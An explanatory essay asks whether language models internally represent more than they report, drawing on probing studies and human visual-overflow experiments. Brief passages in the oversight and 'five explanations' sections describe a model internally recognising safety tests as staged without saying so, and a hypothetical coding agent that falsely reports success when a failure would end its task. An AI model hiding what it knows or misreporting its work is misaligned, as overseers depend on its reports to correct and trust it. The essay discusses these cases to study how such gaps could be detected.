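# Do language models represent more than they can report, and how would we know?

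## Internal states, reports and the gap between them

A language model can hold information in its internal states that never appears in its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The model answered YES every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A simple classifier using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, sorted the same conclusions correctly about nine times in ten.

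It is hard to tell whether a language model represents more than it can report, because its answer comes at the end of a long computation and information can be lost at several points along the way.

### From a question to an answer

That experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is tiny by current standards. The prompt contained the premises, a candidate conclusion and the question "Does this conclusion follow from the premises by logical deduction?" The model had to answer with only YES or NO.

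The first step splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3 models have a fixed vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model looks up each token in a table to get the list of numbers that represents it. In Qwen3-0.6B, the list has 1,024 entries, according to an architecture table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

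Each list then passes through 28 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

activation after layer = activation before layer + attention output + feedforward output

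The attention part fetches information from earlier positions, so the end of the prompt can draw on premises from a hundred tokens before. The feedforward part works on one position at a time. An activation, or hidden state, is the list of 1,024 numbers that the stream holds at one layer for one token. In the early layers it encodes little beyond the token's identity, but by the last layer it holds the information the model uses to predict the next token.

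That prediction uses only the activation at the last position. The model multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose YES has a logit of 12 and NO a logit of 9. YES is then *e*³, or about 20, times as probable as NO. The software running the model picks either the top-scoring token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the whole computation for each further token. Researchers use the word readout for everything between the activation and the finished answer: the projection to logits, the choice of a token and the resulting wording.

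With a 300-token prompt, the residual stream takes on about 8.6 million values (300 tokens, 28 layers, 1,024 numbers each) before the model writes anything, while a YES or NO answer gives the reader at most one bit. The answer doesn't even show the logits, since the model can write the same word whether YES leads by 3 or by 0.1. So it is trivially true that more goes on inside a model than comes out. The interesting cases are those in which the answer leaves out the information that was requested, even though the model represents it.

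### Probes, and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations, leaving the model unchanged. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight, adds the results, and classifies a high total as "valid" and a low one as "invalid". Training finds weights that work on examples whose labels the researcher already knows.

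*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used a typical method. The researchers fed the model true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the activation at the last token in one layer. They fitted a probe to the activations from 70% of the statements and tested it on the other 30%. Villuri and colleagues used a stricter test. Their problems came in 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. They trained a probe on 29 structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30, so a probe that had only memorised familiar patterns of argument would have done badly.

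When a probe succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning that someone with the right probe weights can predict it from the model's activations. But the researcher supplied the labels, and the model may not use the pattern that the probe found. *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats an old warning that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

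The standard score for a probe is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", after the graph from which it comes. It has a simpler meaning than the name suggests: the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) writes it in this form:

AUC = P(positive score > negative score) + ½ P(positive score = negative score)

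Take five conclusions, two of them valid.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.4 |
| C | no | 0.6 |
| D | no | 0.3 |
| E | no | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two valid conclusions (A and B) with each of the three invalid ones (C, D and E) gives six pairs. The probe scores A above C, D and E, and scores B above D and E but below C. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. Giving all five conclusions the same score would also produce an AUC of 0.5, because every pair would be a tie.

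AUC measures how well the probe ranks the conclusions, regardless of the threshold between yes and no. With a threshold of 0.5 in this example, the probe classifies A and C as valid and gets three of the five conclusions right. Adding 0.5 to every score puts all five above the threshold, so the probe classifies them all as valid and gets two right. Its AUC is still 0.83 because the order has not changed.

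On this scale, Qwen3-0.6B's answers score exactly 0.5 because they are all the same, while the probe on its activations scores 0.96. Villuri and colleagues also ran the probe layer by layer. It scored between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. They take the slow rise as a sign that the model computes the verdict, since a probe that only picked up on the wording should have scored well in the earliest layers.

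### What a report can be about

A language model's report is the text it produces in answer to a question about a fact, an input or itself. Each of these kinds of report needs a different check.

A model asked whether Paris is in France has to draw on what it learned in training, and its answer can be checked against the facts. If the answer is wrong, the model may simply not know the right one. The error points to a gap between what the model represents and what it reports only if the model also encodes the right answer. *Not One Belief* cites earlier research in which models encoded the correct answer while generating a wrong one.

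The logic task is different because everything the model needs is in the prompt. The same is true of questions about which language a passage is in or which word came third in a list. These cases are the easiest to study because whoever wrote the prompt knows what a full and correct report would contain and can vary it. They are also the closest to the experiments on human vision in which people glimpse a display and then say what was in it.

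Introspective reports are a model's reports about its own processing. They are checked against the computation itself, but accuracy alone is not enough to show introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model. It may have learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. Ideally, the report would come from what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this using hunger. You know that you are hungry without having to watch your own behaviour, and other people can't know it that way.

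*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models have privileged access to their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature had been high or low, and other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence alone. The model was no better at judging its own temperature than the other models were. It generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the actual setting. Since each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, it can infer the temperature from its own sentence, just as an outsider would. Models have done better on other tests, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys several, calls the evidence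 for privileged access mixed.

The question "Are you sure?" can be about how likely an answer is to be correct, which is a question about the world, or about what state the model was in when it gave the answer. These two kinds of report are easy to confuse, but evidence about one does not settle the other.

### Information, access and experience

Whether a language model represents more than it can report is a question about information and its use, and one can answer it without settling disputes about conscious experience. The philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, what it is like to see a colour or feel a pain. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block did not make speech a requirement, because he wanted to leave room for chimpanzees,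 but he thought reportability was often the best practical guide to access. Information can also guide behaviour without access in this sense. A patient with blindsight, shown a vertical line in the blind part of the visual field, says that he saw nothing, yet correctly guesses "vertical" when the experimenter offers him a choice. Block and others have argued that people also have experiences to which they lack access, a thesis known as overflow. Not everyone accepts that the two kinds of consciousness can occur separately. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache hold that when information becomes globally available in the brain, that availability is the person's consciousness of it. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors observe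 that most researchers think access consciousness is possible in principle for AI systems, while phenomenal consciousness is much more controversial.

### Oversight by asking

People supervise AI systems in large part by asking them questions and reading the answers. A user asks whether the program passed its tests, how confident the model is, or whether it followed the instructions. This assumes that the model's reports include what it represents internally.

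There are reasons to doubt that a model's answers reflect its internal states. Villuri and colleagues point out that the final stage of training rewards answers that people accept but does not directly supervise the internal states, so the answers could stop matching them. This possible mismatch is why a "lie detector" that reads the computation instead of the answer is appealing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, presents evidence that models can report and reason with only a small part of what they process. In some safety tests, the researchers found internal signs that a model had recognised the situation as staged when its output gave no hint of this.

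A gap between what a model represents and what it reports is not necessarily a lie, though. An honesty evaluation tests whether a model's statements match its beliefs, so it matters whether the model could have stated the belief. If the information was in the activations but the model could not use it in its answer, a false answer is closer to a malfunction, and rewarding the model for candour may do nothing to fix it. If the model could have reported the information and answered falsely anyway, that is more worrying. The text alone does not show which of these happened. Someone who read all 1,200 answers from Qwen3-0.6B would reasonably have concluded that it could not do the task.

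Anyone can question a commercial model, but usually only the company that runs it can read its activations. An outside tester who suspects a gap between the model's internal states and its reports has to rely on better questions, and perhaps the logits if the company provides them.

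## What the human overflow experiments show and what they leave open

People who glimpse a card full of letters tend to insist that they saw more letters than they can name. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, pointed out that asking them "What did you see?" doesn't settle whether they are right, because a full answer would have to include what they have already forgotten. He instead asked about only part of the card, and chose the part after the card had gone.

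### Sperling's experiment

Five participants looked into a tachistoscope, a viewing box that lights up a card for a precise fraction of a second. Each participant focused on a faint cross and pressed a button. Half a second later, the card lit up for 50 milliseconds, usually too brief a time to move the eyes. The fullest cards had twelve letters and digits in three rows of four.

In the whole report, participants filled in a grid with everything they had seen, guessing where necessary. Sperling counted a symbol only if it was in the right square. Participants averaged 4.3 correct out of twelve, and almost the same number on cards with six or eight symbols. On the six- and eight-symbol cards, scores stayed flat as the exposure rose from 15 to 500 milliseconds.

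In the partial report, a tone sounded as the light went off and told the participant which row to write down: high for the top row, medium for the middle, low for the bottom. Sperling chose the tones at random, so nobody could know during the flash which row would matter. He then estimated how much the participant had available when the tone sounded:

letters available = average number correct in the cued row × number of rows

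Participants named about three of the four symbols in the cued row, which gives an estimate of 9.1 of the twelve symbols on the card. If they had kept only the 4.3 symbols they named in the whole report, spread evenly over the card, they would have named about 1.4 per row. Sperling compared the method to a short school exam, which can measure a whole year's learning as long as the students don't know the questions in advance.

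Betting on a row can't explain the result. Suppose someone can hold only four symbols and always reads the top row. That person scores 4 when the high tone sounds and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.33. Multiplying by the three rows gives an estimate of 4, which is what the person can actually hold. Sperling did find people betting, mostly when the tone came late, but betting this way doesn't raise the estimate.

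The surplus had almost vanished within a second. When a tone sounded just before the flash, participants got 82% of the cued row right, which implies that 9.8 symbols were available. When it sounded one second after the flash, they got 38%, which implies about 4.6, hardly more than in the whole report. Sperling thought that people were reading from a fading image. Participants told him the letters still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after the flash, and showing a bright blank field after the card roughly halved their scores.

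Sperling called the figure of 9.1 symbols a lower bound, since a better procedure might turn up more. It is also an average, calculated by multiplying 76% accuracy by twelve symbols. The result would be the same whether people held nine symbols perfectly and lost three, or had fairly good but uncertain evidence about all twelve.

In another of his experiments, the cards had two letters and two digits in each of two rows, and the tone now meant "only the letters" or "only the digits". The estimate was only 0.2 above the whole report. Similar cards had shown a large surplus when the tone indicated a row, so the information was probably there, but people could not select it by category in the time they had. A researcher who had tried only this cue would have concluded that there was no surplus.

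### Cues that come a second or more later

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme found in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (2003) that a much later cue could still work. Participants saw a set of rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then the rectangles again. One of the rectangles might have turned. A cue pointed to that rectangle, and participants said whether it had changed.

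Because a guess is right half the time in a task like this, researchers convert the scores into a capacity, known as Cowan's K:

K = (hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1) × number of items

The hit rate is the share of real changes that the person notices, and the correct rejection rate is the share of unchanged trials that the person calls unchanged. Someone with a hit rate of 90% and a correct rejection rate of 85% on eight rectangles has a K of (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) × 8 = 6. Someone who guesses at random scores 50% on both and has a K of zero.

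Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) ran a similar task in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, with up to 32 rectangles and ten participants, who had each practised for three hours. The table gives the capacities from the 2003 experiment, which used eight rectangles, and from the 2008 experiment that used 32 white rectangles on a black background.

| When the cue appeared | Capacity, 8 rectangles | Capacity, 32 rectangles |
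|---|---|---|
| During the first display | almost 8 | not tested |
| 10 milliseconds after it | not tested | close to 32 |
| During the blank gap | 6 to 7 | about 16 |
| With or after the second display | 4 | a little over 4 |

Some of the capacity measured with the earliest cue came from an after-image of the rectangles on the retina. White shapes on black leave a strong after-image, and when Sligte and colleagues switched to red shapes on an equally bright grey, capacity with the earliest cue fell to about 17. A brief flash of light before the cue removed the difference between the two kinds of display.

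That doesn't explain the results at one second, when a flash of light had no effect but a screen of irrelevant rectangles in the same places eliminated the whole advantage. The researchers concluded that the visual cortex keeps a large but fragile record for at least four seconds unless new shapes overwrite it. Landman and his colleagues had also tried pointing to a wrong rectangle first and then to the right one. This didn't impair participants' performance, so selecting one item doesn't destroy the rest.

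Sceptics replied that people might have grouped the rectangles into a few larger figures. To prevent this, Sligte and colleagues rotated all the uncued rectangles between the two displays, but a control experiment showed that the rotation made the latest cue harder to use and increased the earlier cue's advantage by about 20%. They then tried letters, digits and astrological symbols, which are hard to group, and the cue between the displays still roughly doubled capacity. It is less clear whether this reveals a separate memory store. According to *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice*, a 2021 study, most researchers think that such cues act within ordinary working memory, the small store that people use for reasoning and reporting. Either way, the test without a well-timed cue missed information that people had.

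### Block's argument

The evidence so far concerns information, and Block wanted to use it to draw conclusions about experience. The obstacle is what he calls the methodological puzzle, which *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) illustrates with a patient known as G.K. A brain injury stops G.K. from noticing things on his left when there is something on his right. When he denies seeing a face on the left, the area of his brain that responds to faces is almost as active as when he reports seeing one. He may have an experience of a face that he can't report, or the activity may need something more to become an experience, and his denial can't settle which because both accounts predict it.

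The usual way to decide would be to identify what happens in the brain whenever people definitely have an experience, then look for it in G.K. But researchers pick out the definite cases by asking people, so the brain processes used for reporting are active in all of them. Counting those processes as part of experience makes unreported experience impossible, while leaving them out allows for it before looking at any evidence.

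Block's way out is to stop looking for a direct test and ask which theory best explains all the data, reports included. His argument from the experiments goes roughly like this:

1. People who see these displays say that they see all or nearly all of the items.
2. A cue that comes after the display has gone lets them report or compare almost any item, so detailed information about nearly all of them lasted until the cue.
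3. The working memory behind their reports holds about four items.
4. The best explanation of the first two premises is that people really do experience the specific shapes of nearly all the items.
5. Experience therefore has a larger capacity than working memory. This is overflow.
6. Systems with different capacities must differ at least in part, so the brain's machinery for experience is not just its machinery for access.

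Block supports the third premise with evidence from outside these experiments. Rhesus monkeys that watch someone drop apple slices into two buckets choose the fuller bucket when the buckets hold three and four slices, but choose at random when they hold three and eight. Finally, he argues that neuroscience offers a mechanism for overflow if we assume that experience doesn't include access, and he counts this fit between psychology and neuroscience as a reason to accept the assumption.

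"Access" here has the narrow sense of being in working memory, where speech and reasoning can use an item without a further step. Any single letter on Sperling's card is accessible in a broader sense, because the right tone would let the subject report it. Block claims that the letters are not all in working memory together.

Most of the dispute is over premise 4. To infer an experience before the cue from the cued reports, Block has to rule out several other explanations of the same scores.

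### Was the detail experienced?

The uncued letters may have been stored unconsciously. Dehaene and Naccache divide information in the brain into what a person can never access, what the person could access by attending to it, and what is in the global workspace, their name for the system that makes information available to speech, memory and reasoning. They hold that people experience only what is in the workspace. On their view, the rest of Sperling's card seems visible because a person can attend to any part of it. Block calls this the refrigerator light illusion, after someone who thinks the light is always on because it is on whenever he looks.

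Blindsight patients hold information unconsciously, but they deny seeing anything, whereas Sperling's participants said they saw the letters. Block thinks we need a good reason to overrule them. He argues that the impression of seeing the letters can't come from noticing how easily one can name them, because people have it even when nobody asks them to name any. This argument is weak, because people look things up at will all day and could bring the expectation that they can to the experiment.

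An experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and his colleagues provides better evidence. They showed people 12 dots of a five-by-five grid and then, after a pause, another 12. Participants either tried to find the one empty square or rated how much the two sets looked like a single grid. The ratings correlated almost perfectly with success at finding the empty square, so people's descriptions of what they see deserve some trust. But a rating is also a report, so the experiment can't show that anyone experienced something they had not accessed.

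Dehaene and his colleagues also cite change blindness, in which people who think they see a whole scene miss a large change to it. Block replies that a person can see both versions and fail to compare them. Two of the psychologists behind the original experiments, Daniel Simons and Ronald Rensink, later agreed that change blindness doesn't show that people represent little of the scene.

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett object that a state that cannot influence behaviour is not conscious. *In defense of a distinction* (Phillips, 2026) replies that Block never needed such a state. The letters on Sperling's card could influence behaviour as soon as the tone sounded.

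Another reply is that people do experience something of every letter, but less than they think. In *How rich is consciousness?* (2010), Kouider, de Gardelle and two colleagues argue that people access different levels of a stimulus independently. Someone might be aware of a few strokes and curves without being aware of which letter they form, and expectation would fill in the rest. On this account, the tone helps people work out a letter from fragments they already had. *Consciousness isn't all-or-none* provides some independent support, reporting evidence that one feature of a letter can reach awareness while another does not.

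Block replies in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011) that this requires a peculiar "generic" experience of a letter, but of no particular letter. He doubts that people experienced Landman's rectangles this way, since the rectangles stayed in plain view for half a second. People also detected changes equally well whether size and orientation changes were mixed at random or only size changed, so the information they retained was fairly specific. But this result leaves open how much of the detail they experienced before the cue.

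Summary impressions raise the same difficulty. Bronfman and his colleagues showed people rows of coloured letters and asked them to remember the letters in one row. People could also judge how varied the colours were in the other rows, without remembering fewer letters. The researchers took this as evidence of rich experience, reasoning that nobody can judge the variety of colours without registering the individual colours. Critics answered that the visual system could compute the variety from the individual colours, with only the result becoming conscious. A later study also found that making the judgement does impair performance in peripheral vision.

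Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum, in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* (2017), reject a view that Block shares with many of his critics, that visual memory is a series of ever smaller stores. They emphasise probabilistic processing instead. If people hold uncertain evidence about every item, it is much less clear what it means to say that one store contains nine letters and the next contains four.

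### Did the cue change the experience?

Block's argument assumes that the cue gives people access to an experience they already had. The cue might instead help produce the experience after the display has gone, an objection Phillips has long raised to arguments from Sperling's results. Claire Sergent and her colleagues have evidence that something like this happens. They showed people a barely visible striped patch and then drew attention to where it had been. People identified the patch better and said they saw it more clearly, even when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch.

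The group's latest study, *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace* (Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues, 2026), used written words. A French word appeared for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that made it very hard to see. About a fifth of a second later, participants heard a word that was related to it ("porcupine" after "hedgehog") or unrelated ("automaton"). They named the written word, said whether it had been in capitals, and rated how visible it had been.

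When the cue was a related word, people were better at naming the written word and at telling whether one had been shown, but no better at saying whether it was in capitals. The researchers concluded that the cue had brought the word's meaning to consciousness after the masks had destroyed the record of how it looked.

A spoken cue such as "porcupine" can also help people guess the word. To correct for guessing, Rimsky Robert and colleagues counted how often people who heard an unrelated cue named a word that fitted it, and subtracted that rate. They also considered whether people had seen only a few letters, such as "edg", and worked out the rest. If so, when people named the word correctly, they should have known its case equally often after related and unrelated cues. In the first experiment, with 15 participants, they were right about the case in those cases 92.9% of the time after an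 unrelated cue and 86.3% after a related one.

The difference supports the researchers' account, but it is modest. Assuming people guessed at random when they didn't know a word's case, they knew it about 86% of the time after an unrelated cue and about 73% after a related one. So even after a related cue, they had probably seen what most of the words they named looked like.

These results weaken the inference from "people could report it after the cue" to "people experienced it before the cue". They don't show that Sperling's tone created an experience, because his participants said they saw the letters, whereas the masked words were close to invisible.

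### The dispute since 2024

Some researchers think the questions in these experiments are too narrow and prefer to let people describe what they saw in their own words. An earlier study showed people photographs for 67 milliseconds each and asked for five words about each one. Different people often chose the same words for a photograph, and often chose words that did not fit the other photographs. The researchers took this as a sign of rich experience.

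Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, tested this measure by degrading the photographs. They ran the experiment with original, blurred and black-and-white images, using about 200 people each time, and then repeated all three versions. If the measure captured what people experienced, scores should have fallen for the degraded images, but they didn't. Scores also correlated with how common a word is in English, and people often listed things that were not in the photograph, some of which fit the general scene. An open question gets a longer report, but some of the extra detail comes from what people expect to see.

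The conceptual dispute also remains unresolved. In 2025 Mudrik and several colleagues called Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness confused, and proposed that a conscious state must meet both a phenomenal and an access condition. Phillips objects that this settles the matter by definition. He argues that the two concepts are different and that whether experience ever occurs without access is still an empirical question. He seems right, but distinguishing the concepts doesn't provide a way to test whether experience occurs without access.

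Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, are pessimistic about a resolution. They cite a review that found at least 29 theories of consciousness, each with its own conception of what needs explaining, and argue that even the most widely debated evidence has done little to help researchers decide between them. There is much wider agreement on the claim about information. Block, Dehaene and Naccache all accept that people briefly hold more information than they can report at once, and this is the claim that has a direct counterpart in language models.

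### Questions for any reporting system

A cue may reveal content that was already there, or it may create that content. Sperling's tone gave no information about which letters were on the card, so a correct answer had to come from the card. But the cue "porcupine" narrows down the answer by itself. A tester can measure how much a cue helps by itself by presenting it to someone who never saw the display, and researchers can run the same check in cueing experiments on language models.

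A person who knows only that a row contained four letters, and not which four, may still sincerely say "I saw them all". To show whether someone has specific content or only a generic impression, a test has to include alternatives that fit the same impression but differ in detail, such as the same rectangle at another angle.

Successful cueing shows that information was stored in a retrievable form, but not that it was in use before the cue. Evidence of use has to come from other behaviour. For example, a masked word that people can't detect may still speed up their response to a related word, which shows that the brain has processed its meaning.

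It remains unclear whether capacity or the question asked limited what participants reported. Sperling's participants got 90% of a row right when they had to write down only one row of an eight-letter card, but only 69% of the first row right when they had to write the other row afterwards. The form of the answer also matters. The advantage from a cue lasted a few hundred milliseconds when people had to name letters and up to 1.5 seconds when they only had to say whether a rectangle had turned. Block attributes the difference to the second question being easier.

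## What would count as representing more than one can report

Every language model represents more than it can report, if the claim is about capacity. Information theory measures capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most log₂ 150,000 bits, or about 17. An activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times as much.

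An activation can hold more information than a single token, but this is weak evidence that a model represents more than it can report, because a report can be longer than one token. About 3,800 tokens would match the activation's capacity, and current models routinely write answers of that length.

The model may also leave most of this room unused. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text a single input vector can hold. They froze a model, put one extra vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce a chosen passage from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The model can predict much of ordinary prose without the vector, so they also measured how much information the vector itself added. For passages from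 books, it added about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the theoretical room. Even that took a deliberate search, since an input vector normally stands for a single token.

A claim worth testing has to be about particular information, which a researcher can find inside the model but not in its reports.

### Information lost on the way to the answer

Call the property of interest Y. It might be whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The mutual information between Y and some signal X is the amount by which seeing X reduces an observer's uncertainty about Y:

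I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before X is known, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. When half the conclusions are valid, H(Y) is 1 bit. Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, so its answers carried 0 bits about validity, but its activations must have carried at least half a bit, given how well the probe did.

According to the data-processing inequality, processing a signal can lose information about Y but can never add any. If a process computes Z from X, with no other source of information about Y, then I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X). For the steps that lead to a one-token answer, this means:

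I(Y; activations) ≥ I(Y; logits) ≥ I(Y; answer)

Villuri and colleagues followed this chain to find where their model lost its verdict. The inequality gives the direction of any loss but not its size. Both steps could preserve all the information about Y, making the answer as informative as the activations. Whether a model loses a given piece of information, and where, has to be measured.

### Why Shannon information is a poor measure

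Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, gives odd results at the input end of the computation. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so they can't carry more information about Y than the prompt does. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves a version of this, that information about the input can't increase from one layer to the next. Yet the validity probe did much better in the later layers of Qwen3-0.6B than in the early ones.

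The activations don't carry less information than the prompt, either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed this for BERT, an early language model, on the assumption that no two sentences produce the same activations. Some function must then turn the activations back into the sentence S, and the inequality applies in both directions:

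I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; activations) ≥ I(Y; S)

The researchers noted that searching the activations for grammar is pointless on this measure, because the activations must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption that different prompts produce different activations for the type of model that now writes most AI text. The distance between two prompts' final activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. They found weights that gave the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. They then showed that random starting weights fall outside the small set with probability one and that standard training never moves the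 weights into it. Coarse rounding could still give two prompts the same activation, but billions of comparisons on six models found no such pair.

They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. It tries tokens until one reproduces the activation at the first position, then does the same for each later position.

The activations therefore contain every answer that follows from the prompt, however hard it is to work out. If that were enough for representation, a model that had just read a difficult math problem would represent the solution before starting to solve it.

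### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, traced the problem to Shannon's ideal observer, who can carry out any computation. They replaced this observer with one who has to choose from a limited set of prediction methods, 𝓥. Usable information is how much X improves the best prediction that the set allows:

I_𝓥(X → Y) = H_𝓥(Y) − H_𝓥(Y | X)

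H_𝓥(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any method in 𝓥 can achieve when given X. The surprise is −log₂ of the probability the method assigns to the true value of Y. H_𝓥(Y) is the same quantity without X. If 𝓥 contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose someone intercepts an RSA-encrypted order that is equally likely to mean "attack" or "retreat". Anyone with the public key could decrypt it given unlimited computing power.

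| Observer | Usable information in the encrypted order | Usable information in the decrypted order |
|---|---|---|
| Has unlimited computing power | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reads English but can't break codes | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Usable information can also take values in between. An observer who gives one of the two orders a probability of 90%, and is right nine times in ten, still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, so the usable information is 0.53 bits.

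Decrypting the order leaves the Shannon information unchanged but raises the usable information for the English reader from 0 bits to 1. A language model's layers can have the same effect, which is why a probe can do better at layer 16 than at layer 4. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. For the same reason, a model that reasons in writing can reach a conclusion that no simple probe could have read from its activations at the end of the prompt.

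The amount of usable information depends on the observer, and even two similar probes can disagree. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B's failed attempts at mathematics problems. Some attempts had been ruined by a single step, while others could have been rescued at any point. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right scored a random ruined attempt higher than a random rescuable one 76% of the time. A second probe, which read the same layers but was trained differently, did so only 40% of the time.

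What an activation represents depends on how the model's later layers turn it into behaviour. A linear probe is a stand-in for those layers, and may be a poor one.

### Five explanations for a missing answer

When a report leaves out a piece of information, there are five possibilities:

1. The information is absent, in the sense that the model has not put it in a usable form.
2. It is decodable but unused. A probe can read it, but it makes no difference to the model's behaviour.
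3. The model uses it but does not report it under any prompt that researchers have tried.
4. The model can report it, but the prompt did not elicit it.
5. The model can report it and withholds it.

To show that a model represents more than it can report, we would have to find information that the model uses but cannot report. Finding information that the model merely did not report is not enough, because the prompt may have failed to elicit it or the model may have withheld it.

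A second experiment by Villuri and colleagues gives a likely example of a missing representation. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of moves on a grid and a claimed final position. The wrong positions were the right answers to other lists, so the position alone did not show whether the claim was correct. For lists of four to six moves, the probe's AUC was only 0.58, compared with 0.70 for two or three moves. The model had apparently not computed where the longer paths ended.

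But a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be in a form the probe can't read. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) reports, for example, that researchers could not decode the identity of a face from scans of certain macaque brain areas, although recordings from single neurons show that these areas strongly represent it.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to tell whether it uses the information in its activations. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes removing the information about a property Y from an activation while leaving everything else in it unchanged. If the model relies on that information, it should do worse at the task. A researcher can also change the activation so that it indicates the wrong value of Y, and check whether the model behaves as if that value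 were true. If the model's behavior doesn't change, it may have another copy of the information elsewhere. Without such a test, even a formal measure of hidden knowledge, which compares internal scores with output probabilities, can't show that the model uses the information.

Once a researcher has shown that a model uses a representation, the next step is to try to get the model to report it. A single success refutes the claim that the model can't, but no number of failures can prove it, because the claim covers every possible prompt and there are about 10¹⁰³ prompts of just 20 tokens. The human experiments show how easily a tester can go wrong. Sperling's surplus almost disappeared when the tone picked out letters or digits instead of a row. A finding that a model can't report something is therefore meaningful only alongside the prompts, examples and answer formats that the researcher tried.

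Evidence about the mechanism can make it more credible that a model represents more than it can report. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests comparing a model's whole representational system with its "J-space", the part positioned to influence its verbal output. Information that the model uses but that never enters the J-space would be a much better candidate for unreportable information than information the model merely failed to report in a few tests.

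If a different prompt produces the report, the first prompt simply failed to elicit it, as long as the new prompt doesn't give away the answer or lead the model to work it out afresh. For example, four worked examples raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on logic questions from 50% to 81%, mainly by correcting a badly placed threshold between YES and NO.

Withholding is harder to establish. The researcher needs a question that normally elicits the information, and then has to change only the consequences of answering. For example, a coding agent might admit to a failed test when nothing depends on it, but report success when a failure would end its task. If its activations encode the failure in both cases, and the agent uses that information elsewhere in its work, ignorance can't explain the false report. But mentioning the consequences also changes the prompt's wording, and small changes in wording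 can shift a model's answers. The comparison therefore needs control prompts that change the wording as much but put nothing at stake.

### When a decodable pattern is a representation

In one way, this research is easier with models than with people. Block's puzzle arises because researchers identify experiences by asking people about them. Researchers can record a language model's activations without asking it anything, and they can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. But people dispute whether a pattern that a probe can decode counts as a representation.

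One tradition in philosophy ties representation to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world, and probes are relevant evidence that they do.

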